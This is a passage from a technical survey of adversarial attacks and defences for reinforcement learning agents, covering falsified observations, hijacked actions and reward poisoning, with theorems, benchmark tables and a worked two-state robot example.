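Theorem 5 bounds the loss of any given policy. The bound depends on the total variation distance D_TV between two action distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. With c for the constant,

max over s of [ V_π(s) − Ṽ_π(s) ] ≤ c × max over s and s† in B(s) of D_TV( π(· | s), π(· | s†) )

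c = 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] × max |R|

The proof takes an existing bound on the difference in value between any two policies and applies it to π and the policy the victim effectively follows under attack. The 1 in the brackets covers reward lost by taking different actions in the same states, and the much larger second term covers reward lost because the victim ends up in different states.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, c = 2 × (1 + 0.9/0.01) = 182. The robot's values lie between 0 and 10, so it cannot lose more than 10. The bound is therefore uninformative once the action distributions differ by more than 10/182, or about 0.055.

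Even below that threshold, the bound is loose. For example, a robot might stay with probability 0.85 on a "bench" reading and 0.80 on a "corridor" reading. The distance is 0.05, so the bound allows a loss of up to 9.1. Solving the Bellman equations gives state values of 5.73 and 3.69 without an attack, and 4.53 and 2.60 when the attacker swaps every reading, so the actual loss is at most 1.2.

A longer horizon weakens the bound. With γ = 0.99, c is 19,802 and the largest possible loss is 100, so the bound becomes uninformative once the distance reaches about 0.005. For a deterministic policy, the distance is always 0 or 1, so the theorem guarantees either no loss or nothing. The theorem is useful in practice because a designer can try to reduce the quantity on the right-hand side during training.

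### Finding strong attacks in large problems

A simulated animal or a video game has too many states to list, so we can't iterate the Bellman equation over them. Most experiments take B(s) to be a small box around the true state, with each coordinate within ε of its true value. The attacker still has to search this box at every step.

Early methods searched for a false state one step at a time. Pattanaik and colleagues' method follows the gradient of the victim's Q function towards a false state that triggers a low-value action. It fails when the Q function is inaccurate, and many algorithms don't learn one. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed two attacks that don't need the victim's own Q function. Maximal action difference looks for the false state that changes the victim's action distribution most. Robust Sarsa learns a new Q function by observing the fixed victim, with a penalty that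 keeps the estimates stable under small changes of action. It then follows the gradient of this new function.

All three are short-sighted. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an attacker that only prevents the victim from taking the best action at each step. An attacker that planned ahead could lead the victim into a trap.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses a neural network as the attacker. This learned adversary takes into account how its changes will affect later steps. It outputs a change to the true state, which the program clips to keep the result inside B(s). Training it doesn't require access to the victim's gradients. One test used Ant, a simulated four-legged body whose state consists of 111 numbers. With ε = 0.15, maximal action difference cut an ordinary agent's average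 score from 5,687 to 1,759, Robust Sarsa cut it to 268, and the learned adversary cut it to −872.

The method has trouble with images, because the attacker's "action" is then an entire false image. Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, divides the work between a "director" and an "actor". It relies on the fact that false observations matter only through the action probabilities they produce, and there are usually far fewer actions than pixels. The director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a direction d in which to push those probabilities. The actor, an optimisation routine that doesn't learn, searches B(s) for the false state that pushes them furthest in that direction:

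g(d, s) = argmax over s† in B(s) of ‖π(s†) − π(s)‖, subject to π(s†) − π(s) pointing along d

If the victim is deterministic, the director picks an action and the actor tries to make the victim choose it. The robot has only two actions, staying and moving, so the director chooses between those two directions, and the actor picks the reading that pushes the robot further in the chosen direction.

Considering only the furthest pushes doesn't rule out an optimal attack, because Sun and colleagues show that some optimal attack always lies on the outer boundary of the policies that the attacker can induce (Theorem 4). An optimal director therefore yields an optimal attack if the actor solves its search exactly (Theorem 7), but in experiments the actor only approximates the solution. Unlike the learned adversary, the actor also needs the victim's network.

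In the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, PA-AD lowered a standard agent's score from 21 to −21 by changing each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fifth of the change Huang and colleagues used in 2017. The learned adversary, given the same number of training steps, lowered the score only to 20. On Ant, PA-AD brought the ordinary agent down to −2,580. But the learned adversary did more damage on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner with only 17 state variables, where it reached −660 and PA-AD reached −356.

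### Training a victim against false observations

Early attempts to defend agents by training them on false observations went badly. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a method by Behzadan and Munir that periodically adds falsified states to the experience from which a game-playing agent learns. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on Pong, with half the frames attacked during training, the agent's score without an attack fell to about 10, and an attacker could still force it down to −21.

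Zhang and colleagues had a similar result on Hopper, a one-legged simulated body, with PPO, a standard algorithm for training neural network policies. An agent attacked on half of its training steps scored 174 when tested without attacks, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training. This was a weak version of adversarial training, because the attack looked for false states with a low estimated value, which they point out is the wrong objective. The value of a false state doesn't measure how well the agent will do if it acts on that false state while in the true one.

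Their own defence follows from Theorem 5. It adds a penalty to training, the policy regulariser, that grows with the largest change the attacker could cause in the victim's actions. A PPO agent draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, and its penalty is

½ Σₛ max over s† in B(s) of [ μ(s†) − μ(s) ]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [ μ(s†) − μ(s) ]

where the outer sum runs over the states visited in training. For a game-playing agent that always takes the action with the highest Q value, the penalty applies when a false observation could change which action that is, or come close to doing so.

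Each update now includes a search for the worst s†. Plain gradient ascent cannot start from the true state, because the penalty is smallest there and its gradient is zero. One solution is to add random noise to the search. Another is convex relaxation, which computes an upper bound on the penalty over the whole box and reduces that bound instead.

The bound can also certify that no false observation in the box changes a given action. With pixel changes of up to 1/255, every action the regularised agent took in Pong was certified, and it kept its perfect score of 21. In RoadRunner, its score under attack stayed near 44,700, but only 47.5% of its actions were certified. If some actions can change, guaranteeing the total reward requires tracking every way the game might then continue, which Zhang and colleagues consider impossible for most tasks.

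The regulariser makes the policy smoother but doesn't teach the victim to plan for bad information. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give the example of a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. In fog, the wide bridge is the better choice, however steadily the traveller walks. Similarly, a strong enough penalty forces the robot to act the same way on both readings, which makes attacks harmless but also stops the robot from using its sensor. On Hopper, the strongest penalty tested in the learned-adversary work cut the unattacked score to 1,436.

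The same work proposes alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) to address the planning problem. The victim trains against a frozen attacker, then the attacker trains against the frozen victim, and the cycle repeats. The victim faces a POMDP when the attacker is frozen, so memory can help. ATLA therefore works best with an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next, and with the regulariser added.

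Alternating training doesn't guarantee a stable result. If the robot and its attacker each switched fully to the best response, they would cycle endlessly. The attacker swaps the readings, so the robot reverses its responses. The attacker then reports the true readings, the robot returns to its original policy, and the attacker swaps the readings again. ATLA updates both policies in small steps instead, but it still has to find an equilibrium while both are changing.

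Sun and colleagues also used PA-AD as the training opponent, a combination they call PA-ATLA. They then tested all the defences against both trained attackers, with ε = 0.15:

| Task | Defence (all with PPO) | No attack | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | None | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| Ant | Regulariser | 4,292 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA with regulariser | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
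| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| HalfCheetah | Regulariser | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA with regulariser | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |

On Ant, the regulariser and ATLA were both weaker against PA-AD than against earlier attacks, where they had looked like solid defences. PA-ATLA's good score in the last column is partly due to being tested against the same method it was trained against. It also did about as well as ATLA against the learned adversary, which was not used in its training.

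### Results from 2025 and 2026

ATLA needs about twice as much experience as ordinary training, because the attacker has to learn as well. Nakanishi and colleagues' method, VALT, removes the need for this extra experience. When the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, its value function is also the negative of the victim's under the same attack, so the attacker doesn't have to learn it separately. VALT uses the victim's value estimates to identify which false observations would lower the victim's expected return most.

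It also softens the attacker, which no longer always chooses the worst observation. VALT-SOFT draws a false observation s† with probability proportional to p(s† | s) exp(−V(s, s†)/α′), which favours harmful observations. Here p is a uniform distribution over the box, V(s, s†) is the victim's estimated value if it sees s† in state s, and α′ controls how strongly the attacker favours harm. VALT-EPS uses a fixed probability to decide whether to show the worst observation it can find or a uniformly random one.

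VALT builds on SAC, an algorithm that can reuse old experience. It needed 1 million steps on HalfCheetah, compared with 10 million for ATLA. For each defence, Nakanishi and colleagues report the average score under the most damaging attack in a set that included the learned adversary and PA-AD.

| Defence | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SAC) | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
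| Regulariser with PPO | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| Regulariser with SAC | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| ATLA | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,235 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 2,700 |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |

VALT has a clear lead on HalfCheetah. Its lead on Hopper means less, since SAC without any defence loses little there. Agents trained with the 2020 regulariser have the best scores on Ant and Walker2d, but the regulariser's results are inconsistent. Its PPO agent leads on Ant, though it needed 10 million steps to VALT's 3 million, and scores worst of all on Walker2d. Its SAC agent leads on Walker2d but scores worst among the defended agents on Ant. Scores also vary widely between episodes. For example, VALT-SOFT's score of 2,757 on Ant has a standard deviation of about 1,300.

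Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. On Ant with ε = 0.15, Sun and colleagues used PA-AD to reduce a regularised PPO agent's score to −1,296. In Nakanishi and colleagues' later tests, no attack, including PA-AD, reduced a regularised PPO agent's score below 3,196. The two groups attacked different trained agents, and Nakanishi and colleagues used versions with memory where the available code provided them. Whatever the cause, the gap of about 4,500 points is larger than most differences between defences in either table.

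Researchers also haven't settled how strong attacks should be during training. Schott and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on reward-preserving attacks, stress that the effects of false observations accumulate over a run. The victim can be left with nothing to learn from if the attack is too strong, and learns little if it is too weak. Nakanishi and colleagues saw the first problem on Ant, where VALT-SOFT's training broke down if every observation was false. An even mixture of true and false observations generally worked well.

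All these scores are upper bounds on a victim's worst-case reward, because a stronger, untried attack may exist. PA-AD proved to be such an attack against agents trained with the regulariser or ATLA. A certified lower bound on the reward would hold against every attack in the feasible set. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* addresses such bounds for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes.

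## What happens when the attacker changes what the agent does?

An action attack bypasses the victim's policy, so an attacker who can replace every action can keep the robot from earning any reward, however it behaves. Useful models therefore give the attacker only partial control. Tessler and colleagues proposed two such models in 2019, both with a budget α between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic model, the attacker occasionally replaces the whole action, while in the noisy model it shifts every action a little.

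### Occasional takeovers

In a probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the victim's action goes through with probability 1 − α at each step, and the attacker's goes through with probability α. If the victim follows π and the attacker follows ν, the environment receives an action drawn from

(1 − α) π(a | s) + α ν(a | s)

The attacker picks the actions that minimise the victim's discounted reward, but chance decides when it gets control. The best value the victim can secure satisfies

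V(s) = (1 − α) maxₐ Q(s, a) + α min_b Q(s, b)

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The victim's choice appears only in the first term of V(s) and the attacker's only in the second, so each can optimise without knowing what the other will do. The victim can always maximise its term with a single action, and the attacker can minimise its own the same way, so a deterministic policy is enough for both and it doesn't matter which of them commits first (Proposition 1). The two choices can't be separated like this when the attacker falsifies observations, because the effect of a false observation depends on how the victim responds to it. This is why flipping a coin helped the robot in the previous section but wouldn't help it here.

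With α = 0.1, the robot should still stay at the bench and move there from the corridor. The attacker does the opposite whenever it gets control, so

V(bench) = 0.9 [ 1 + 0.9 V(bench) ] + 0.1 [ 0.9 V(corridor) ]

V(corridor) = 0.9 [ 0.9 V(bench) ] + 0.1 [ 0.9 V(corridor) ]

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the values differ by 0.9. Substituting this difference back gives 8.19 at the bench and 7.29 in the corridor, down from 10 and 9 without the attack. For any α, the values are 10(1 − α)(1 − 0.9α) at the bench and 9(1 − α)² in the corridor. At α = 0.5 they are 2.75 and 2.25, the same as for the coin-flipping robot, because the action that the motors carry out is then also a coin flip.

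An attacker can change which policy is best, though it doesn't in the robot example so far. Suppose there is another bench at the top of a staircase that gives a reward of 1.1 per step, and "move" sends the robot down the stairs permanently. Without an attacker, staying there is worth 11, which is more than staying at the ordinary bench. With α = 0.1, its value satisfies V = 0.9 (1.1 + 0.9V), so V is about 5.2. A robot that expects takeovers should give up the extra 0.1 per step and work at the ordinary bench.

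The separation also makes the problem easier to solve. Tessler and colleagues' policy iteration finds the victim's best response to a fixed attacker, then improves the attacker's policy by looking one step ahead, and repeats. Each round shrinks the largest error in the values to at most γ times its previous size. In a softer version, the attacker moves only a fraction η of the way towards its improved policy, and the factor becomes 1 − η + γη. For the robot, where γ = 0.9, setting η = 0.5 raises the factor from 0.9 to 0.95.

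A sudden push is the physical fault that fits this model best. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds failing actuators, which are the motors and valves that turn commands into movement, and patients who refuse or forget the medicine a system has recommended, or overdose on it. The model treats even forgetful patients as if they chose the worst possible moment or dose, so its values are pessimistic for faults that have no attacker behind them.

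### Constant interference

In a noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the environment carries out a blend of the two choices:

a† = (1 − α) a + α b

where a is the victim's action and b is the attacker's. This requires actions that can be averaged, such as forces or steering angles. The robot with two places has no action that is nine parts "stay" and one part "move", so the model doesn't apply to it.

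When the attacker can change the agent's actions, a deterministic policy may not be enough (Proposition 4). Tessler and colleagues prove this with a single-state problem in which actions range from −1 to 1 and the reward is the square of the executed action. The victim wants the executed action to be near −1 or 1, while the attacker tries to move it towards zero.

When α = 0.1 and the victim always chooses 1, the attacker chooses −1, so the executed action is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the reward is 0.8² = 0.64. If the victim instead chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the attacker can't predict which it will be. The cross terms cancel, so the victim's expected reward is 0.9² + 0.1² × b², where b is the attacker's action. The attacker minimizes this by choosing b = 0, which gives the victim 0.81.

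Randomising works only if the attacker has to choose before it sees the victim's action. In the meta-MDP of McMahan and colleagues, the attacker intercepts the action, so it would see the 1 or the −1, pull the other way and hold the victim to 0.64 again. They use this to show that a victim gains nothing from randomising against such an attacker. Whether a real attacker can see the command before altering it therefore matters as much as how far it can alter it. In the probabilistic model, seeing the command makes no difference because the attacker discards it.

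An attacker who changes a robot's actions has a similar effect to a robot being heavier or lighter than its designers assumed. Extra weight acts like a force that opposes every movement, so it resembles small, constant interference more than an occasional push.

### From false readings to hijacked motors

Against a fixed policy π, every observation attack has an equivalent action attack. An action attacker who knows π can let the victim see the true state, then replace its action with one drawn from π(· | s†), the distribution the victim would have used if the state had been falsely reported as s†. The rewards and transitions are then the same as under the false report. An observation attack is thus an action attack limited to the action distributions that the policy would produce on feasible observations.

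For example, suppose the robot follows its usual policy and an attacker swaps its reading with probability 0.1 at each step. The robot then does the opposite of what it should with probability 0.1, just as it would if the attacker reversed its actions equally often. Both attacks give the same equations and the same values, 8.19 and 7.29.

The reverse doesn't hold, because an action attacker can also force actions that the policy wouldn't take on any feasible observation. In an experiment by McMahan and colleagues, the victim crosses a 10-by-10 grid in 20 steps, earning 1 for each step on which it enters or remains in the goal cell and losing 20 each time it enters lava. Without an attack, its best policy earns 3. The attacker can interfere only in two corners of the grid, where it can make any change to the surface it controls. The optimal observation attack reduced the victim's total to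 −100 by tricking it into lava, and the optimal action attack reduced it to −160 by steering it there directly. A shortest-path policy presumably moves away from the goal in few cells, so false positions couldn't produce every move the attacker wanted. An attack on the true state reduced the total only to 0, since a victim placed in lava walks straight out.

The size of an observation attack is also a poor guide to the α of the matching action attack. A PR-MDP attacker can reproduce π(· | s†) in state s only if

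(1 − α) π(a | s) ≤ π(a | s†) for every action a

because the victim keeps a share 1 − α of the control and the attacker can only add to what is already there. Consider again the robot that stays with probability 0.85 on a "bench" reading and 0.80 on a "corridor" reading. The total variation distance between its two responses is only 0.05. At the bench, an attacker needs α of about 0.06 to imitate a false reading. In the corridor, it has to cut the probability of moving from 0.20 to 0.15, which takes α = 0.25. Liu and colleagues point out that a PR-MDP attacker never shifts the victim's behaviour by more than α in total variation distance. This example shows that the converse fails, and that an attacker may need a much larger share of control than the distance suggests.

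All of this assumes that the victim's policy stays fixed. A victim that knows about the attack and can change its policy is in a very different position in the two cases. The table gives the robot's values from the bench under two policies:

| Attack | Usual policy | Always stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Reading swapped with probability 0.1 | 8.19 | 10 |
| Reading swapped at every step | 0 | 10 |
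| Motors hijacked with probability 0.1 | 8.19 | 4.74 |

A robot that starts at the bench can ignore its sensor, but every policy relies on the motors to carry out its actions. When the attacker controls the motors one time in ten, no policy achieves more than 8.19. Switching to "always stay" makes the result worse, because the robot no longer walks back after the attacker has driven it into the corridor.

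The victim of an action attack still sees the true state. If the problem has a fixed number of steps, the victim can work backwards from the last one, choosing at each step the action that gives the best result after the attacker's worst replacement. McMahan and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time. With false observations, they show that even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard to compute, so there is probably no efficient general method.

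### From hijacked motors to a changed environment

An action attack can also be written as a change to the environment. To a victim whose choices go through only with probability 1 − α, the world looks like an MDP with different rewards and transitions:

R†(s, a) = (1 − α) R(s, a) + α Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, b)

P†(s′ | s, a) = (1 − α) P(s′ | s, a) + α Σ_b ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, b)

With α = 0.1, the robot lives in the following MDP:

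| Place and chosen action | Expected reward | Next place |
|---|---|---|
| Bench, stay | 0.9 | Bench with probability 0.9, corridor with 0.1 |
| Bench, move | 0 | Corridor |
| Corridor, stay | 0 | Corridor |
| Corridor, move | 0 | Bench with probability 0.9, corridor with 0.1 |

Solving it as an ordinary MDP again gives 8.19 and 7.29.

Each attacker policy ν gives a pair (R†, P†) of rewards and transitions. The pairs for all such policies form an uncertainty set, and the PR-MDP becomes a robust MDP in which the victim plans for the worst pair in that set. Tessler and colleagues write the set as two classes, one for rewards and one for transitions, but the same ν must determine both. If the attacker could choose the two independently, it could combine the low reward of one action with the bad destination of another, a combination that no action in the environment would produce.

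The attacker's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another, a property called rectangularity. Because of this property, the victim can solve the robust MDP state by state with a Bellman equation. Schott and colleagues (2026) note that robust value iteration converges to the optimal policy under the worst attack on the transitions if the states fit in a table.

A designer who uses a robust MDP normally has to specify the uncertainty set, and it is often unclear how to choose it. Here the single number α determines the whole set. For example, the loose wheel that makes the robot's "move" fail half the time changes its transitions in the same way as an attacker with α = 0.5 who always chooses "stay". The loose wheel lowers the corridor's value to about 8.2, while the worst attacker with the same α would lower it to 2.25.

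The set can be too narrow as well as too pessimistic. It contains only mixtures of what the available actions already do. A broken floor that drops the robot into a cellar is outside the set for every α, because neither "stay" nor "move" leads to the cellar. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and accept it in exchange for not having to specify a set.

### Early experiments

For problems too large for a table, Tessler and colleagues trained two neural networks, one for the victim and one for the attacker, with a version of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions. A third network estimated the value of their joint behaviour. They tuned the method on one simulated body, Hopper, and then tried the same settings on others. At test time they replaced some of the victim's actions with random ones and changed the body's mass to values not used in training.

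Both kinds of training beat ordinary DDPG in most of the tasks, even when nothing disturbed the victim. On Hopper, the probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes in the settings could change its results completely. It also had less theory behind it, because the convergence proof covers only the probabilistic model and the networks could represent only deterministic policies.

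On the inverted pendulum, where the task is to balance a pole, victims trained with the probabilistic model did worse than ordinary ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings tuned on Hopper didn't suit the task, or that the attacker was strong enough to make balancing impossible. They also found that giving the attacker more updates per victim update worsened the results, although in theory the order of maximising and minimising shouldn't matter for the probabilistic model. The main tests used random actions and changed masses, so they are better evidence of robustness to faults than to an attacker who has studied the victim.

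*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) studies when an attacker should use its limited budget. Suppose an attacker may hijack the robot's motors exactly twice, starting when the robot is at the bench. It does more damage if it waits a step between the two hijacks. Two hijacks in a row drive the robot into the corridor and then hold it there for one step, which leaves a total reward of 0.9² × 9 = 7.29. If the attacker skips a step after the first hijack, the robot walks back to the bench without earning a reward, and the second hijack drives it out again before it can earn anything. The total is then 0.9³ × 9, or about 6.56.

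Lee and colleagues compared two attacks. The myopic attack changes each action by at most a fixed amount. The look-ahead attack has a total budget for a window of several steps and divides it as it sees fit. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. It runs a copy of the victim in a copy of the environment to the end of the window.
2. For each simulated step, it uses gradients to find a harmful change to the action.
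3. It measures the sizes of these changes and shrinks them until they fit the total budget.
4. It applies only the change for the current step, subtracts the cost from the budget and plans again.

One way to shrink the changes is to subtract the same amount from every size and set any negative result to zero. With a budget of 3, subtracting 1 turns changes of size 4, 1 and 1 into 3, 0 and 0, so the attacker uses its whole budget on the step where it expects to do the most harm. The myopic attacker with the same overall budget would have 1 to use at each step.

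This attack requires a lot of access, because the attacker must know the victim's network, alter the victim's actions and run a copy of its environment. The attacker's planning is also approximate, because the simulated victim carries out its original actions rather than the altered ones. The attacker therefore learns how early changes affect later states only when it plans again at the next step. The attacker also doesn't know the true future reward, so for a victim trained with PPO it uses the probability of an action as a stand-in, assuming that unlikely actions are bad.

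Even so, planning ahead made the attack more effective. In Lunar Lander, where the agent controls a simulated spacecraft with continuous engine commands, the look-ahead attack lowered a PPO victim's score with a total budget of 3 over five steps, while the myopic attack had little effect. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack did visible damage and the look-ahead attack did severe damage. The look-ahead attack's advantage shrank at larger budgets because both attacks then harmed the victim about as much as they could.

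The attack put most of its budget into the vertical engine. In one episode, the spacecraft landed, took off again and hovered until time ran out, burning fuel that counted against its score. Pushing it sideways by then would have gained the attacker little. Lee and colleagues suggest that designers could use such attacks to find which actuators most need protection. Their comparison covers only ten episodes per setting, but they found the same general pattern with another learning algorithm and with several simulated walking bodies.

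### Learning to withstand action attacks

The 2019 policy iteration method requires the victim to know the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. Liu and colleagues studied how much experience a victim needs if it has to learn them. Their victim faces a PR-MDP in episodes of H steps. It trains in a simulator, where it simulates the attacker by taking a harmful action with probability α.

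The algorithm, ARRLC, keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every action value. The victim uses the optimistic estimates to choose its own actions and the pessimistic ones to choose the attacker's. With high probability, the true value of the victim's current policy lies between the two estimates, so the gap between them bounds how far the policy can be from the best one.

To come within a small error e of the optimal robust value, ARRLC needs on the order of

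|S| |A| H³ / e²

episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on this rate for an ordinary MDP, which is the special case α = 0. Preparing for takeovers thus takes no more experience, up to those factors, than learning the task without them.

General methods for two-player games would need more, by a factor of |A| for one that Liu and colleagues list and H² for another. A general game needs a value for every pair of actions the two players might choose together. In a PR-MDP, only one player's action reaches the environment at each step, so a single table Q(s, a) serves both players. The result depends on this structure and on a table of states, and doesn't extend to the noisy model or to neural networks.

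*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a third, additive model for continuous actions. The environment carries out a + δ, where the attacker chooses any δ with all entries between −ε and ε. This differs slightly from the noisy model. If actions range from −1 to 1 and the victim chooses 1, a noisy attacker with α = 0.1 can produce anything from 0.8 to 1, while an additive attacker with ε = 0.1 can produce anything from 0.9 to 1.1.

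Nie and colleagues avoid training a separate attacker, which would need extra experience. They learn a second action-value function, Q_adv, that already assumes the worst interference at every later step:

Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) min over δ of E[ Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

where the victim draws a′ from π(· | s′). The update is a contraction, so repeating it converges to the policy's value under the best attack. Alternating it with improvements to the policy converges to the best policy. In practice, a gradient search finds an approximately worst δ, and the victim maximises a weighted sum of its ordinary value and Q_adv. These two aims can pull the policy in opposite directions. When they do, the version for the algorithm TD3 removes from each gradient the part that conflicts with the other.

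Nie and colleagues report that this improves robustness to several kinds of action attack in continuous control tasks without reducing ordinary performance. However, the convergence theorem doesn't fully apply to the TD3 version, because TD3 learns only deterministic policies. The minimum in the equation is outside the average over a′, so the attacker has to choose δ without seeing the victim's action. As in the squared-action problem, a victim that randomises can then do better than any that TD3 can learn.

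## What can an attacker teach a learning agent by altering its rewards or actions?

An attacker who falsifies the rewards of a robot with a fixed policy can reduce its recorded total to 0, but the robot's real output is still worth 10. If the robot is still learning, the attacker can use false rewards to teach it a different policy. An attacker who controls the actions can do something similar by making the robot learn to associate one action with the consequences of another.

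### The attacker's problem against a learner

The meta-MDP needs a victim with a fixed policy. To handle a learner, Zhang and colleagues, in their work on reward poisoning, add its memory to the attacker's state. A Q-learner's memory is its table of action values, so the attack state is

ξ = (s, a, s′, r, Q)

The attacker sees all of this and adds a number δ between −Δ and Δ to the reward r. The learner updates its table with r + δ, and the new table determines its next action.

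The attacker wants the target action to have the highest value in the learner's table in every state it cares about. It minimises the expected number of steps on which this condition fails, and the attack is feasible if that number is finite. In that case, the learner eventually follows the target policy permanently, except when it explores at random. The size of each change is limited, but changes within the limit are not penalised.

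Even the robot's small table contains four real numbers, so the attacker can't list the infinitely many attack states. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a neural network as the attacker, penalizing it for how far the table was from the desired ordering. In four tests on chains and a grid, a network that started from scratch never taught all the target actions. A network that started from a hand-designed attack and learned to improve on it did much better.

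### How large do the false rewards have to be?

If no reward changes by more than Δ, the learner's table can't drift arbitrarily far. Under standard conditions on exploration and learning rates, Theorem 1 of the paper shows that every entry eventually stays within a band around its true value:

Q∗(s, a) − Δ/(1 − γ) ≤ Q(s, a) ≤ Q∗(s, a) + Δ/(1 − γ)

To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker has to close the gap between their true values. At best it lowers one by Δ/(1 − γ) and raises the other by the same amount, so it fails whenever 2Δ/(1 − γ) is smaller than the gap. The first two thresholds follow from this argument:

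Δ₁ = ½ (1 − γ) × the smallest gap, over all states, between the best action and the next best

Δ₂ = ½ (1 − γ) × the largest gap, over all states, between the best action and the target action

Below Δ₁, the learner finds the optimal policy despite the attack. Below Δ₂, the attacker can't enforce its whole target policy, though it may keep the learner from settling on the optimal one.

The third threshold comes from an explicit attack. The attacker designs a table in which every target action is worth Δ/(1 + γ) more than its true value and every other action in those states is worth the same amount less. It then works out the rewards that would produce this table. The target actions come out on top if Δ exceeds

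Δ₃ = ½ (1 + γ) × the same largest gap as in Δ₂

The fourth threshold, Δ₄, which has no formula, is the point above which a faster attack, described below, never needs a change larger than its limit.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the thresholds with a chain of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1, so the learner should always move right. The attacker wants it to move left into the wall when it reaches the leftmost state. In the robot example, the target policy π† is to move at the bench and stay in the corridor, which yields no reward. The gaps are 1.9 at the bench and 0.9 in the corridor.

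| Threshold | What it guarantees | Chain | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ | Below it, the learner finds the optimal policy | 0.0069 | 0.045 |
| Δ₂ | Below it, the attacker can't enforce the target policy | 0.0069 | 0.095 |
| Δ₃ | Above it, a fixed rule for changing rewards succeeds | 0.132 | 1.805 |
| Δ₄ | Above it, the fast attack never reaches its limit | 1 (by simulation) | Depends on the learning rate |

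Whenever the target differs from the optimal policy, Δ₃ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times Δ₂. That is a factor of 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99, so for a far-sighted learner the theorems leave a wide range between Δ₂ and Δ₃ undecided. In experiments on the chain, attacks succeeded with Δ = 0.1, so Δ₃ isn't tight.

### Two ways to mislead the robot

For the robot, the exact threshold is 0.5. Suppose the attacker adds Δ to the reward of every target action and subtracts Δ from every other reward. The target policy then earns Δ per step and is worth 10Δ in both places. Staying at the bench once before returning to the target policy is worth (1 − Δ) + 0.9 × 10Δ, or 1 + 8Δ. The target policy is better if 10Δ > 1 + 8Δ, which means Δ > 0.5.

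Varying the changes over time doesn't lower this threshold. A Q-learner that has settled on the target can't value it at more than 10Δ in the long run, because no target action ever appears to earn more than Δ. Staying at the bench forever appears to earn at least 1 − Δ per step, so its value is at least 10(1 − Δ). When Δ is below 0.5, staying at the bench therefore has the higher value.

This attack uses small changes, but the attacker has to make one at every step, even when the robot follows the target policy. If the attacker leaves the rewards for the target actions unchanged, the target policy is worth 0. To make staying at the bench worth less than that, the attacker has to lower its reward by slightly more than 1. A reward of −0.1 is low enough for staying at the bench, and also for moving there from the corridor. Each change at the bench is about twice as large as before, but the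 attacker makes it only when the robot deviates from the target policy.

How often that happens depends on the learner. Regret is the reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. An efficient learner's total regret over T episodes grows no faster than about √T. If the target looks better than any deviation by a margin m, each deviation adds at least m to the apparent regret, so

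number of deviations ≤ regret / m

The total size of the attacker's changes then also grows like √T. Over a million steps, an attacker who changes every reward by 0.51 makes changes totalling 510,000. If the robot deviates a few thousand times, the changes made by the attacker who intervenes only on those steps total a few thousand. The difference is smaller for a learner that never stops exploring. The Q-learner in the chain experiments takes a random action on one step in ten, so with two actions it would keep deviating on about one step in twenty.

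### Why it helps to see the learner's table

A non-adaptive attack, such as Δ₃, makes changes that depend only on the state, the action and the next state. Δ₃ changes the reward function once, and its success then depends on the learner trying every action often enough to discover the new best policy. With random exploration, this can take time exponential in the number of states, because reaching the far end of a chain of states may require many exploratory moves in a row in the same direction.

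An attacker who sees the table can lead the learner where it wants. The Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues works as follows:

1. It ranks the target states by their distance from the start and begins with the farthest.
2. It alters rewards along the way so that the learner heads for that state.
3. Once the learner is there, it alters rewards until the target action has the highest value.
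4. It moves on to the next target state and preserves what it has already taught.

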